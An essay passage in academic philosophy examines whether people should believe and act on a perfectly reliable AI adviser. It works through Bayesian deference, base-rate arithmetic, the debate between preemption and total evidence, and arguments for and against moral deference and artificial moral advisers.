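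Even if everybody followed the adviser, this wouldn't show that they should. The Moscow participants accepted answers chosen to be wrong by ordinary standards, and people who work with automated systems can become complacent and stop checking them. For the same reason, an AI judge's ability to persuade people is at best an incomplete test of its judgment, and public acceptance of its rulings would not by itself make it legitimate. Refusal doesn't show that the advice is bad either. If most people turned down a perfect adviser, the supporter could say they were mistaken, but would need to defend that claim with an argument about what it is rational to believe rather than another survey.

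## What a known-reliable adviser should do to our beliefs

A radiologist looks at a scan and thinks that the lump is probably benign. The idealised adviser answers that it is malignant. She can't consistently believe that every answer the adviser gives is correct, that it answered "malignant", and that the lump is benign. The thought experiment stipulates the first, and she has just read the answer on her screen, so she should stop believing that the lump is benign.

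This is the strongest part of the argument for deference. It doesn't depend on how people actually respond to machines, so the experiments on algorithm aversion are irrelevant to it. Someone who rejects a factual claim from a source she knows to be always right is being inconsistent. It is harder to say whether the same is true of questions of right and wrong. The reasoning also applies only to beliefs. A patient who knows that her lump is malignant still has to decide whether to have a risky operation, and that also depends on what she wants from the years she has left.

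It also depends on the word "every". If the radiologist knows only that *nearly* every answer is correct, her three beliefs are consistent, and she needs probabilities as well as logic to work out what to think.

### The deference principle

Formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, represents how confident someone is in a claim as a number between 0 and 1. Its basic rule for experts is that your probability for a claim, given that the expert's probability for it is *x*, should also be *x*:

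P(H | the expert's probability for H is *x*) = *x*

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) illustrates deference to a reliable adviser with a local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60 percent, yours should be 60 percent too, whether you started at 20 percent or 90.

According to Elga, treating the forecaster this way means deferring to her on two things, her information and her judgment. The principle fails if either is defective. If she has excellent data but is visibly drunk, you should defer to her judgment only partially. If she is sober but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, her 5 percent for rain is too low for you to adopt. You should still use her opinion, but what you want is the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat like this a *guru*, as opposed to an *expert*, and writes the rule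 as

P(H | the adviser has probability function P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever you know and the adviser doesn't. The rule can be hard to apply. A patient who remembers a symptom on the way home usually can't tell how much it would have changed the diagnosis, and would do better to phone the doctor. With an AI she could just add the symptom and ask again.

An expert in this sense needn't always be right. A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain on a day that stays dry hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The idealised adviser's answers are always true, so there is no exception for when you have information it lacks. If you have seeded the clouds and the adviser says it won't rain tomorrow, then it won't rain, whether or not the adviser knew about the seeding.

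Elga thinks that complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that "not even a perfect advisor deserves absolute trust", because we should not be certain of our ability to identify good advisers. This remark bears directly on premise 2.

### Why 99 percent is so far from 100

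Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 1 percent, meaning that this is how likely it is before anyone asks the adviser. The adviser affirms it. Suppose also that the adviser is equally reliable on true claims and false ones. With *p* for the prior and *r* for the reliability, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(true | affirmed) = *rp* / [*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)]

Among 100,000 such claims, 1,000 are true and 99,000 are false. An adviser with a reliability of 0.99 correctly affirms 990 of the true claims and wrongly affirms 1 percent of the false ones, which is another 990. So a claim it affirms has only a 50 percent chance of being true. With a reliability of 0.999, it affirms 999 true claims and 99 false ones, and the chance rises to about 91 percent. With a reliability of exactly 1, it affirms no false claims, and the chance is 100 percent.

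The table adds a much less likely claim.

| Reliability | Claim with a prior of 1% | Claim with a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.999999 | 99.99% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, a claim the adviser affirms is still more likely false than true if its prior probability was lower than the adviser's error rate. Only a perfectly reliable adviser can make any claim believable by affirming it, however unlikely the claim was. It is therefore a mistake to reason about a very good adviser as if it were perfect. An AI that is right 99 times in 100 may well be better than any doctor, but a patient it diagnoses with a disease that affects one person in 100 still has only an even chance of having it.

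The assumption of equal reliability also matters. A machine that answered "no" to all 100,000 claims would be right 99 percent of the time, but its answers would provide no information. The share of correct answers doesn't show whether the errors are missed tumours or false alarms, and you need to know which they are unless the adviser is perfect and makes neither.

An unlikely answer can still be credible. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, that number had a prior probability of one in a million. Readers rightly believe it because a misprint could have produced any of the other 999,999 numbers, and so was very unlikely to produce this one. The table is for yes-or-no questions, where an adviser has only one way to be wrong.

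An example illustrates Elga's point about identifying advisers. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that an adviser is perfect and 0.1 percent sure that it is broken and answers yes or no at random. If it affirms the claim with the 1 percent prior, the claim is now about 95 percent likely to be true, which is close to the certainty that full deference would require. But if it affirms the claim with the one-in-a-million prior, the probability that the adviser is perfect drops from 99.9 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the claim remains almost certainly false. This is because a perfect adviser would almost never affirm such a claim, since such claims are almost never true, whereas a broken one would do so half the time.

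As in the eggplant case, it can be right to change your mind about the adviser when an answer is shocking enough. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a doctor whose advice has always been sound until one day she tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. You should then stop treating her as your medical authority. But as *Preemptive Authority* argues, some outrageous expert judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is not a reason to reject a judgment. In the table, the same one-in-a-million claim goes from absurd to an even bet as the adviser's reliability increases.

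This means premise 2 is ambiguous. In the everyday sense, people know plenty of things they wouldn't bet their lives on, such as where they parked the car. If people know in that sense that the adviser is perfect, they should believe nearly everything it tells them, but not necessarily its most surprising answers. For it to follow that they should believe *all* of it, premise 2 has to mean that they are completely certain the adviser is perfect. Such certainty is strange, because someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly 1 can never lower it by Bayes' rule, whatever she learns later, so she would have to accept the claim about eggplants.

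None of this lets people dismiss the adviser whenever they disagree with it. Elga describes two friends who judge a horse race and start out thinking they are equally good at it. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. Elga says it would be absurd for either to treat the disagreement as evidence of being the better judge, on the grounds that the other had just made a mistake. A doctor who logged every disagreement with an AI as the AI's error would be doing the same thing. After a year, by her own records, she would be the more reliable of the two, even though she hadn't checked a single diagnosis. She can count an answer against the adviser based on how unlikely it was on the evidence, compared with how likely a mistake was, but her disagreement itself is no extra evidence.

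### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Philosophers who agree that we should defer to experts disagree about whether our own reasons should still count when we do. Some hold the *preemption* view, that the expert's judgment replaces our own reasons. Others hold the *total evidence* view, that it is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest.

Preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it mainly to explain political authority. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. Summarizing the book in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she writes that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". On her view, I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out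 for myself. The authority doesn't need to be a person. Zagzebski mentions GPS systems, though she thinks they lack the trust between someone who gives guidance and someone who accepts it.

Jäger divides preemption into two demands. The first is to adopt the authority's opinion, including its degree of confidence. The second is to base your belief only on the fact that the authority holds it, and not on your own reasons. You can meet the first demand without meeting the second. For example, a student who proves a result and then finds it in a textbook believes what the textbook states, but also has the proof as a reason to believe it.

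Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation he decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly through C and D at 5,500 feet. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off without answering, and Bocheński eventually followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor hadn't known the trainee's reasons, and that they were good ones. On the preemption view, Bocheński should have stopped relying on his calculations once the instructor had spoken. On the total evidence view, his calculations still counted as evidence, though perhaps not enough to justify overruling an instructor who had flown the route many times.

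Both views need the condition that the adviser is reliable, not just more reliable than the person it advises. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, imagines "ignorant Al", who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and "sophomore Sue", who is slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would do better to copy Sue than to trust himself, but this doesn't justify him in believing what she tells him. He should probably have no opinion. So showing that an AI is more reliable than people isn't enough to show that people should believe it.

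### Lange's case for weighing

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this debate to machines, first arguing that some AI systems qualify as *artificial epistemic authorities*. Like human experts, they give useful answers in a field where they are in a much better position than the person asking, and their reasoning is often hard for that person to follow. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons. Lange argues that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, and that this is a reason to drop the requirement. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also defend comparing AI to experts, without claiming that an AI is an expert. They suggest that something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

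Lange then sets out *AI Preemptionism*, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. He acknowledges that if a system reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgment into its answers seems likely to make them worse. Some narrow systems also lack the fatigue and some of the biases of human experts, and can improve much faster than people. But he thinks three standard objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is a machine.

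Human experts don't know everything and can make mistakes, so they may overlook something a layperson knows. Lange expects users to assume that an AI system with a superb record must already have considered their reasons. Users may then defer to it more completely than to a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to notice.

Another objection is that preemption can trap people in bad communities. Someone who grew up among cranks will pick cranks as authorities and then have no reasons left with which to question them. Lange argues that AI makes this trap harder to see, because algorithms can shape what users read and a machine shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, that make us suspicious of a person.

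The last objection is that deferring to the AI means losing good reasons. A doctor who replaces her own assessment with an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the case the AI weighed most heavily. She has given up reasons she understood and received only an answer. Lange calls this "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding".

His alternative is that a system's output should be a *contributory reason*, which the user combines with her own. In practice, she should defer by default, and withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

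- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange claims three advantages for this account. Doctors and engineers who have to watch for these situations will keep their skills. The account also gives a reason for human oversight that is based on getting the facts right and doesn't rely on moral or political values. And it explains why distrusting an AI can be rational when nobody has demonstrated its reliability. Lange thinks few systems in use would easily meet his standard, though some medical imaging tools come close when they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

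Lange defines his view as weighing the system's output together with your own reasons, but under his rule you defer unless one of the four situations arises, in which case you stop and reconsider. A defender of preemption could accept most of this rule. Jäger reports that the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, lets laypeople reject a supposed authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications in another field. These exceptions are quite close to parts of Lange's list. The two views really differ over the last situation, where you have your own evidence about the very question you are asking.

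The objections also differ in how much they depend on the machine being fallible. The objections that users might wrongly think it infallible, or might be trusting a crank, don't apply to an idealised adviser. Only the objection that a doctor can end up with an answer but no understanding applies to a perfect adviser as much as to a mediocre one.

### The reply from track records

The best argument for preemption is that adding your own weaker judgment to the adviser's makes you less accurate. In Raz's original example, someone is deciding whether to sell some shares, with advice from a financial expert who is right more often than he is. He will be right as often as she is if he always follows her advice, and less often if he sometimes overrides it.

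Suppose an AI reads 90 of every 100 scans correctly, a doctor reads 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both will be right on 63 scans, only the AI on 27, only the doctor on 7, and neither on 3. If the doctor always follows the AI, she will get about 90 right. If she instead backs her own judgment in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will get about 80.

She might reply that she would overrule the AI only when she was sure it was wrong. That helps if she is right in most of those cases. But then she can catch the AI's mistakes, so the AI was never the superior adviser on those scans. If she can't catch them, feeling sure won't improve her record. Lange's condition about evidence the system didn't consider is sensible because it identifies a situation where she might know better.

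Keren accepts that Raz's argument works for buying and selling shares but denies that it works for belief, because we can suspend judgment on a question, while a shareholder has to either sell or not. If our doctor suspends judgment on the 34 scans where she and the AI disagree, she ends up with 3 false beliefs instead of the 10 she would have if she always followed the AI, but she also misses out on 27 true beliefs. With these numbers, a false belief has to be nearly four times as bad as a true one is good before she should prefer suspending judgment.

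Zagzebski answered that the authority also has the third option, since it can tell us that the evidence is inconclusive. On her view, we do best to believe or withhold belief as the authority tells us. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the scan example. There the AI formed its opinion without knowing what the doctor thinks, so it lacks the evidence that her disagreement provides.

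The example offers some support to both sides. When the doctor and the AI agree, they are right 63 times out of 66 (about 95 percent). When they disagree, the AI is right 27 times out of 34 (about 79 percent). A doctor who weighed the evidence perfectly would therefore go with the AI's answer in both cases and get 90 scans right, the same number as under preemption. But she would also know to be less confident when she and the AI disagreed, and might order another test for those scans, whereas a doctor who had discarded her own reading would be 90 percent confident every time.

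The track-record argument therefore shows only that weighing your own judgment *badly* lowers accuracy, not that weighing it at all does. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, makes a similar point with probabilities. If an authority believes something and you also have a separate reason for it, the two together usually make it more probable than the authority's belief does alone. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has often considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. Jäger isn't persuaded, but the reply has some merit. If the AI has already made the best possible use of every detail the doctor noticed, then her disagreement shows only that she has misread the scan, and 90 percent is the right level of confidence after all.

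Which view is better depends partly on who is weighing the evidence. Few people could work out 79 percent in their heads, and a doctor told to "take her own view into account" might easily give it so much weight that she ends up with the 80 scans. For someone like that, following the AI is the better policy, even though the total evidence view more accurately describes what an ideally rational person would believe. Jäger describes a moderate camp that takes a roughly similar position. Its members deny that deference always requires preemption, but allow that preemption may be appropriate when, for example, a person is completely clueless about the question and knows the authority is highly reliable.

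### When the adviser is perfect and everyone is certain of it

If the AI is right about all 100 scans, the number on which only the doctor is right falls from 7 to 0, so she can gain nothing by weighing. Her evidence still has some force by itself, but it can't change a probability of 1. Dormandy's argument doesn't apply either, since a second reason can't make a claim more probable if it is already certain.

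When a perfectly reliable adviser answers a question within its domain, none of Lange's four situations gives the user a reason to hold back. The question isn't outside the domain, where the adviser's reliability never applied. Any evidence that the adviser is biased or keeps making errors must be misleading. No equally reliable authority can disagree with it, because two advisers that are always right can't contradict each other. The user may well have evidence that the adviser never considered, but its answer is still correct. Lange's rule therefore tells her to defer.

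Both sides of the dispute over preemption, then, would have us believe the idealised adviser. A supporter of the argument therefore doesn't need to settle that dispute, at least for questions of fact.

The preemption and total evidence views can still differ over Jäger's second demand, about what the belief rests on. Suppose the radiologist already thought the lump was malignant because of its ragged edge, and the adviser then confirms it. On the preemption view, she should now believe it only because the adviser gave that answer, while on the total evidence view she can still believe it partly because of the ragged edge. She is certain in both cases, and no future scan could show that one way of believing it was more accurate than the other.

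The difference still matters for two reasons. First, if the radiologist stops being certain about the adviser, she can fall back on her own reasons if she kept them. This matters a lot with real systems, but not in the thought experiment, which rules out her losing that certainty.

The second is understanding, and it remains even if the adviser is perfect. Jäger points out that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons went wrong, not to throw them away and copy down the answer. The radiologist who thought the lump was benign is in the same position. She must accept that it is malignant, but she can still look at the features on the scan that misled her and ask why they did. If she never asks, she will be right about this lump but no better at reading the next one. She may never need to improve if the adviser is always available, and her patient probably won't mind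 as long as the diagnosis is correct.

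## Whether correct answers are enough in moral choices

People don't generally think less of a patient who takes an oncologist's word that a lump is malignant without learning how she could tell. It seems different if he needs someone else's word that suffering is bad. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) explores this difference by comparing two apps. Howell sees nothing wrong with letting Google Maps direct him around New York, which he doesn't know well. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers any moral question a user types in. Before ordering a steak, he could look up whether his pleasure outweighs the animal's suffering. Many people, including Howell, feel that relying on the app like this would be a bad way to live, and the paper tries to explain why.

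He grants most of what supporters of deference assume: that moral questions have objective answers, that some people know many of them, and that users could know the app is reliable. So his objection can't be that the app might get things wrong.

Howell also concedes that deferring can't always be wrong, because young children have to do it, sociopaths often should, and anyone may need to in an emergency. He allows that ordinary adults should perhaps almost always defer when they could not learn the moral truth for themselves without substantial sacrifice. He claims only that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. In a note he compares this to using a flathead screwdriver because no Phillips was available, which was the right choice even though a Phillips would have been preferable.

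So premise 3 could still be true even if Howell is right about everything. His argument puts in doubt the further step to delegation, which depends on the assumption that nothing of value is lost.

### Kinds of moral deference

Howell is interested in beliefs and what sustains them. He is not much concerned with cases where someone follows advice without forming a belief, as he might when he wears the shirt his wife recommends with no view about whether it suits him. Nor is he much concerned with advice you still believe because you have come to see the reasons for it, since that isn't deference.

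In *empirical* moral deference, you accept a moral conclusion from someone because they know the facts better than you do. For example, you might come to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend who knows the science of animal pain says so. Howell finds this mostly unproblematic.

*Derivative* deference means relying on someone else to apply your own values. Suppose your parents ask whether they were good parents, and the honest answer is no. You believe that you shouldn't lie and that you should honour your father and mother, so you ask a priest who shares both values which matters more here. This is a little more troubling, because the priest acts as a kind of moral calculator, weighing your values for you. It is worse if you don't know which of your values he used, because then you can't explain your answer to your parents.

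*Foundational* deference gives you a value that you didn't have and that doesn't follow from the values you did have. An example is a man whose only reason for believing that humiliating waiters is wrong is that his priest told him so. He sees nothing bad in it himself, and nothing else in his outlook supports the belief. Howell finds this kind of deference the most troubling, and Moor's exception for basic values would also forbid it.

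Users of an idealised adviser could be deferring in any of these ways, and they couldn't tell which from a bare answer. Suppose the judge follows its recommendation of eighteen months for the burglar. She is deferring on a fact if the adviser's reason is that he is unlikely to reoffend. But if its reason is that she is mistaken about what prison is for, she has taken on a new view of punishment without noticing.

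### Explanations that fail

Howell doubts that the unease comes only from our inability to tell who the moral experts are, though that is a serious difficulty for real advisers. He imagines a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. The man should probably believe it again. If he also discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief just because he once held it. Yet he has no special reason to think that his former self was incompetent or trying to manipulate him. Howell also thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply deferred to Google Morals, even if everyone knew it was reliable.

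One objection is that deference takes away our autonomy. Howell replies that people can freely choose to consult the app, and then freely choose whether to do what they now know to be right. *Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) makes a similar point about medicine, where patients remain autonomous although doctors know more than they do. Each person still has to pick an expert and decide whether to take the advice.

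Another suggestion is that people who defer act for the wrong reasons. Howell describes Sally and Bobby, who both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so. Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, even though she learned this from the priest.

Howell was most tempted to explain what is wrong with moral deference by saying that working out right and wrong is part of every adult's job, but this doesn't seem to fully explain our unease about Gary the Googler. Gary wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his intuitions. He lacks the patience for moral theory and fears that studying it would make him sophisticated and persuasive but wrong. So he looks up every moral question and does what Google Morals recommends. He seems to fail at his job in the same way as a surgeon who relies on a medical textbook, who would worry us even if he used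 it flawlessly. Unlike the surgeon, though, Gary can reply that he never signed up to be a deep moral thinker, and that if this is his job, he quits. We would be satisfied if a surgeon resigned for similar reasons, but we are still dissatisfied with Gary after he quits.

If we all followed the argument for deference, we would become roughly like Gary. Even with perfect answers available, he has the practical problem of knowing when to ask. Howell points out in a note that recognising a moral matter takes a sophisticated moral sensibility. If Gary doesn't notice that his joke has humiliated a colleague, he won't look up whether to apologise. An adviser that watched him all day and spoke up uninvited could help, but it would be much more intrusive than the one in the thought experiment.

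### Moral understanding

Many philosophers think that what people like Gary lack is *moral understanding*. In the best-developed version of this view, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, summarises, understanding why something is right or wrong consists of a set of abilities. Suppose you believe that it is wrong to hurt dogs for fun because dogs can suffer. You understand why it is wrong if, in the right sort of circumstances, you can:

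- follow somebody else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in your own words;
- work out that hurting dogs is wrong from the fact that they can suffer;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for example about pigs;
- give the right explanation if all you have to go on is that hurting dogs is wrong;
- do the same for the similar conclusion about pigs.

A one-word answer from Google Morals wouldn't give you these abilities. Hills thinks people usually have to develop them through practice, much as they learn to swim.

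Moral understanding is useful because it lets people judge new cases correctly. Hills also thinks that an action has full *moral worth* only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example was a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest, which is right but not morally worthy. Hills extends this to a shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. She would presumably say the same about Sally. "Lying is wrong" is a better reason than "the priest said so", but it leaves out what makes lying wrong, such as what it does to the person who believes the lie.

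None of this shows that people should refuse to defer. Hills took a strict view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), arguing that mature adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony, though she allowed exceptions. In the later paper, she compares the question to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop. Some of us should try to do the same, but others would fail. Likewise, some people should exercise their moral understanding, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do and follow that advice. According to the blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), the value of understanding supports the claim that moral beliefs based on testimony are less than ideal, but not the claim that we generally shouldn't rely on testimony.

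Howell agrees that understanding matters but thinks the account misses something, because two of his characters have understanding and still seem deficient. Sam the Schizoid Ethicist wrote one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another defending deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. He can explain what either theory implies about almost anything. When he has to decide whether to harvest the organs of Healthy Harold to save five people, he asks Google Morals which theory is true. It answers "utilitarianism", so he concludes that he should harvest them. Urkel the Ungrounded Ethicist has no moral intuitions. He gets his basic judgments from the app, such as that unnecessary pain is bad and that one shouldn't hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and can then justify and explain as well as anyone.

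Sam's case doesn't clearly show that deference is the problem, because most readers will think killing Harold is monstrous and may be reacting to that more than to Sam's deference to the app. If the app had answered "deontology" and Sam had left Harold alone, he would seem merely odd. Urkel is a better example because he still seems to lack something important even though nearly everybody accepts his answers.

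The other two characters lack understanding but don't share the failing of people who defer. Alastair the Errant Ethicist has strong intuitions, a worked-out theory and an answer to every objection, but a subtle mistake has led him to a false conclusion. Nobody can understand why a falsehood is true, so on Hills's account he doesn't understand the matter. Unsophisticated Ursula has no theories and leaves explanations to people who are better at them. But she reliably does the right thing, has appropriate feelings about it, and gives others good advice. Howell finds her admirable, although she fails four of the six tests.

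Supporters of the understanding view could answer the Ursula case by adopting a broader definition of moral understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She considers Hills's account too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience is important. On Sliwa's definition, Ursula has plenty of moral understanding, and Urkel has very little when he leaves his phone at home. Alastair's case is still hard to fit, but the definition otherwise matches Howell's verdicts quite well.

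### Howell's answer: character

Howell's own explanation is that beliefs we hold by deference are cut off from our character. A generous person believes that she should give, gives reliably, and feels good about it, without pangs of loss. Her beliefs, feelings and habits reinforce one another. Google Morals can supply the belief without the feelings and habits.

Howell compares this to music. Someone indifferent to opera can reasonably take an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work, and might even learn to recognise great opera. But if it never moves him, he isn't much of a critic. A psychopath who prevents suffering because he has learned that doing so is good, but doesn't care about it, falls short in a similar way. Howell thinks caring matters more in ethics than in skills like tennis. He cites a newspaper report that Serena Williams would rather shop than play tennis. That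 preference doesn't make her any less skilful, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child isn't virtuous, however good he is at rescues.

A person who defers may also fail to connect the new belief to his other beliefs. If he accepts only on authority that early abortion is permissible, he may not know what this implies about infanticide. He may not notice when the new belief conflicts with an old one, so his praise and blame will look random and other people will find him hard to trust. Derivative deference causes less of this problem, because the new belief at least fits the values he already had.

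Hills doubts that deference must have these effects. Someone who learns from a friend that he should help the needy may well be moved to help, and the belief may fit with everything else he thinks. Intuitions can be isolated too, as when someone "just sees" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to any of her other views. Trusting a reliable adviser could also be a first step towards integrated moral judgment.

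Howell can accept that last point, because on his definition a belief that has become fully part of someone's character no longer rests on the adviser. But this makes his conclusion partly true by definition. It is a much stronger objection to stopping at the adviser's answer than to asking for one.

Knutzen draws a similar distinction in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. Suppose a friend tells you how far Arctic foxes range, and also that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. Twenty years later, nobody would mind if your friend's word were still your only reason for the belief about their range, but it would be disappointing if it were still your only reason for the moral belief. Knutzen concludes that there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which other considerations can override. He thinks defenders of moral deference are most convincing about single occasions,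 when the person can reconsider the question later.

Someone who takes a perfect adviser's advice can still work out afterwards why it was correct. Her reflection would have an odd limit, because she already knows that it can't end with her rejecting the answer. But students learn a lot from maths exercises with the solutions at the back of the book, even if they never find a mistake in the solutions. If developing her character matters morally, the adviser would also take that into account, and when she asked whether to consult it on a question, it would sometimes recommend that she work out the answer alone. So the loss that Howell describes is real for people like Gary, but a perfect adviser doesn't make it inevitable.

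### The case for deferring

Moral deference looks stranger in philosophers' examples than in ordinary life. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more, and they know their own interests may affect their judgment. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. The couple and the girl each ask a friend with good judgment and accept the answer. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) uses cases like these to argue that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Other people may be less biased than we are, or better at drawing a particular distinction because they have had more practice, like a doctor who has seen more X-rays.

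Hills would say that the couple are taking *advice*, which they should weigh for themselves, rather than simply believing what they hear. Sliwa answers that perhaps they should avoid further deliberation. If they suspect that self-interest has distorted their reasoning, it could do so again when they reconsider.

She explains the more disturbing examples in other ways. In one, a man watching a child drown phones a friend to ask whether he should jump in and ruin his expensive suit. It is terrible that he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. In another, Eleanor takes a normally reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Her mistake is to trust one person on a question that divides sensible people, like trusting one of several experts who disagree about whether a painting is a Monet. Some people also ask for moral advice to have somebody else to blame.

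If Sliwa's diagnosis is right, an idealised adviser removes Eleanor's difficulty, because she knows the adviser is correct even though other people still disagree about meat. The man at the lake is still alarming, but the problem with him existed before he phoned for advice.

Gopal Sreenivasan defends deference more boldly. In *A Plea for Moral Deference* (2015), he imagines a man whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man lives in a tiny flat with a baby, so he could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or find a friend with a spare couch. He wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, and asks Gina, who he knows is an excellent judge of generosity. She tells him it doesn't, and he believes her without seeing why.

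Sreenivasan agrees that moral understanding is valuable and that it is better not to need to defer. But suppose the host can't understand the answer however hard he tries. He can defer to Gina, guess, or do nothing, and none of these will give him understanding. The value of understanding therefore gives him no reason against deferring, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. This goes further than Howell or Hills, who think something always counts against moral deference by a normal adult.

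If the host could have worked out the answer, Sreenivasan says, any fault lies in his decision not to, and he would be equally at fault if he had guessed. This is persuasive about a single decision but less so about a lifetime of them, because people's ability to understand moral problems depends partly on practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss the danger of moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral problems to technology gradually lose the ability to solve them. A man who had asked Gina about everything since he was twenty might truthfully say at fifty that he had never been able to understand such problems himself.

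David Enoch bases his argument in *A defense of moral deference* (2014) on risk. In an abstract titled *Moral Deference*, he holds that we have a duty to minimise the risk of our own wrongdoing, at least when all else is equal. If an expert is more likely than you to get a moral question right, this duty can require you to defer. He doesn't deny that deference seems fishy, but traces this to the emotions connected with moral judgment. Roughly, we want people to respond to the particular bad thing, such as a friend's pain, and not merely to the fact that something is bad.

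Enoch's duty concerns the person making the decision, but her mistakes often harm somebody else. Suppose a manager has to rule on 100 difficult complaints from employees. She would decide 85 of them fairly by herself, and the adviser would get all 100 right. If she insists on using her own judgment, she gains practice and understanding, but 15 employees get unfair rulings. Refusing directions from Google Maps is different, because the person who refuses them is usually the one who gets lost.

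If Alastair knew that Google Morals was perfect and trusted his own arguments anyway, the people he wronged could reasonably complain that he had treated them recklessly. Sliwa thinks people deserve blame for ignoring moral testimony they believe is reliable, and more blame if they ignore it to make their own actions morally worthy.

The argument from risk is weaker when little is at stake. If a teenager works out for himself whether he owes a friend an apology, he may get it slightly wrong, but the friend loses little and the teenager may learn something. Sreenivasan reports that Enoch thinks working it out yourself can never be the best option if deferring is more likely to give the right answer. That seems too strong for the teenager, but it is much harder to reject for the manager, who could follow the adviser now and study its reasons afterwards. The appeals to understanding and character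 show that Gary lacks something when he defers to a perfect adviser, but not that he acts wrongly. He might act wrongly by refusing to defer when other people would suffer from his mistakes.

### Designing an artificial moral adviser

Several philosophers have proposed machines that would help people make moral decisions without making them like Gary. According to Landes and colleagues, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *artificial moral advisor* (2018) would start from values the user chooses within limits set by moral experts. It would gather relevant facts, warn the user about biases, and recommend whatever best fitted those values. For example, it might tell a donor who wants to do as much good as possible that giving to a local charity she finds moving is a poor use of her money.

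In Howell's terms, a user's deference to a machine that works from her own values would be derivative, so it should do less harm to her character than taking on a new value from a machine. But this design avoids the harder problem of whether to defer to an adviser that is correct whatever the user's values are, since its own advice is correct only if those values are. Landes and colleagues also think that such a machine would discourage people from questioning their values, since most of us believe that ours are better than other people's.

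They prefer a Socratic assistant, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It has no built-in values and doesn't recommend a decision. It supplies facts, points out contradictions and vague concepts, and keeps asking questions, such as why the user thinks their reason is the best one. Another proposal, iSAGE, is a language model that would act as a user's "digital ethical twin". It would draw on the user's past decisions to help them see what they value and whether they live up to it.

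Landes and colleagues describe a choice between *authority machines* and *inspiration machines*. The difference is like that between telling someone it is raining and pointing at the window so that she sees for herself. An authority machine tells you to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. Wording alone doesn't settle which kind a machine is, because "are you sure you want the steak?" can be an instruction in disguise, and a user can treat a flat assertion as something to think about. An inspiration machine has to seem worth listening to without its advice seeming final, which Landes and colleagues admit is difficult.

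Asking questions instead of giving answers would be especially difficult for a machine that everyone knew to be perfect, since its users would want the answer. If a machine is fallible, this approach may let users catch its mistakes. A perfect machine makes none, so the only remaining benefit is what users learn, and they might still reach the wrong conclusion. A teacher can let a pupil struggle with a problem because nobody gets hurt if he fails. It would be hard to justify doing the same to a doctor who has to decide within minutes whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. The sensible design would probably give her the answer and save the questions for later.

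### Whether a machine can stand behind its words

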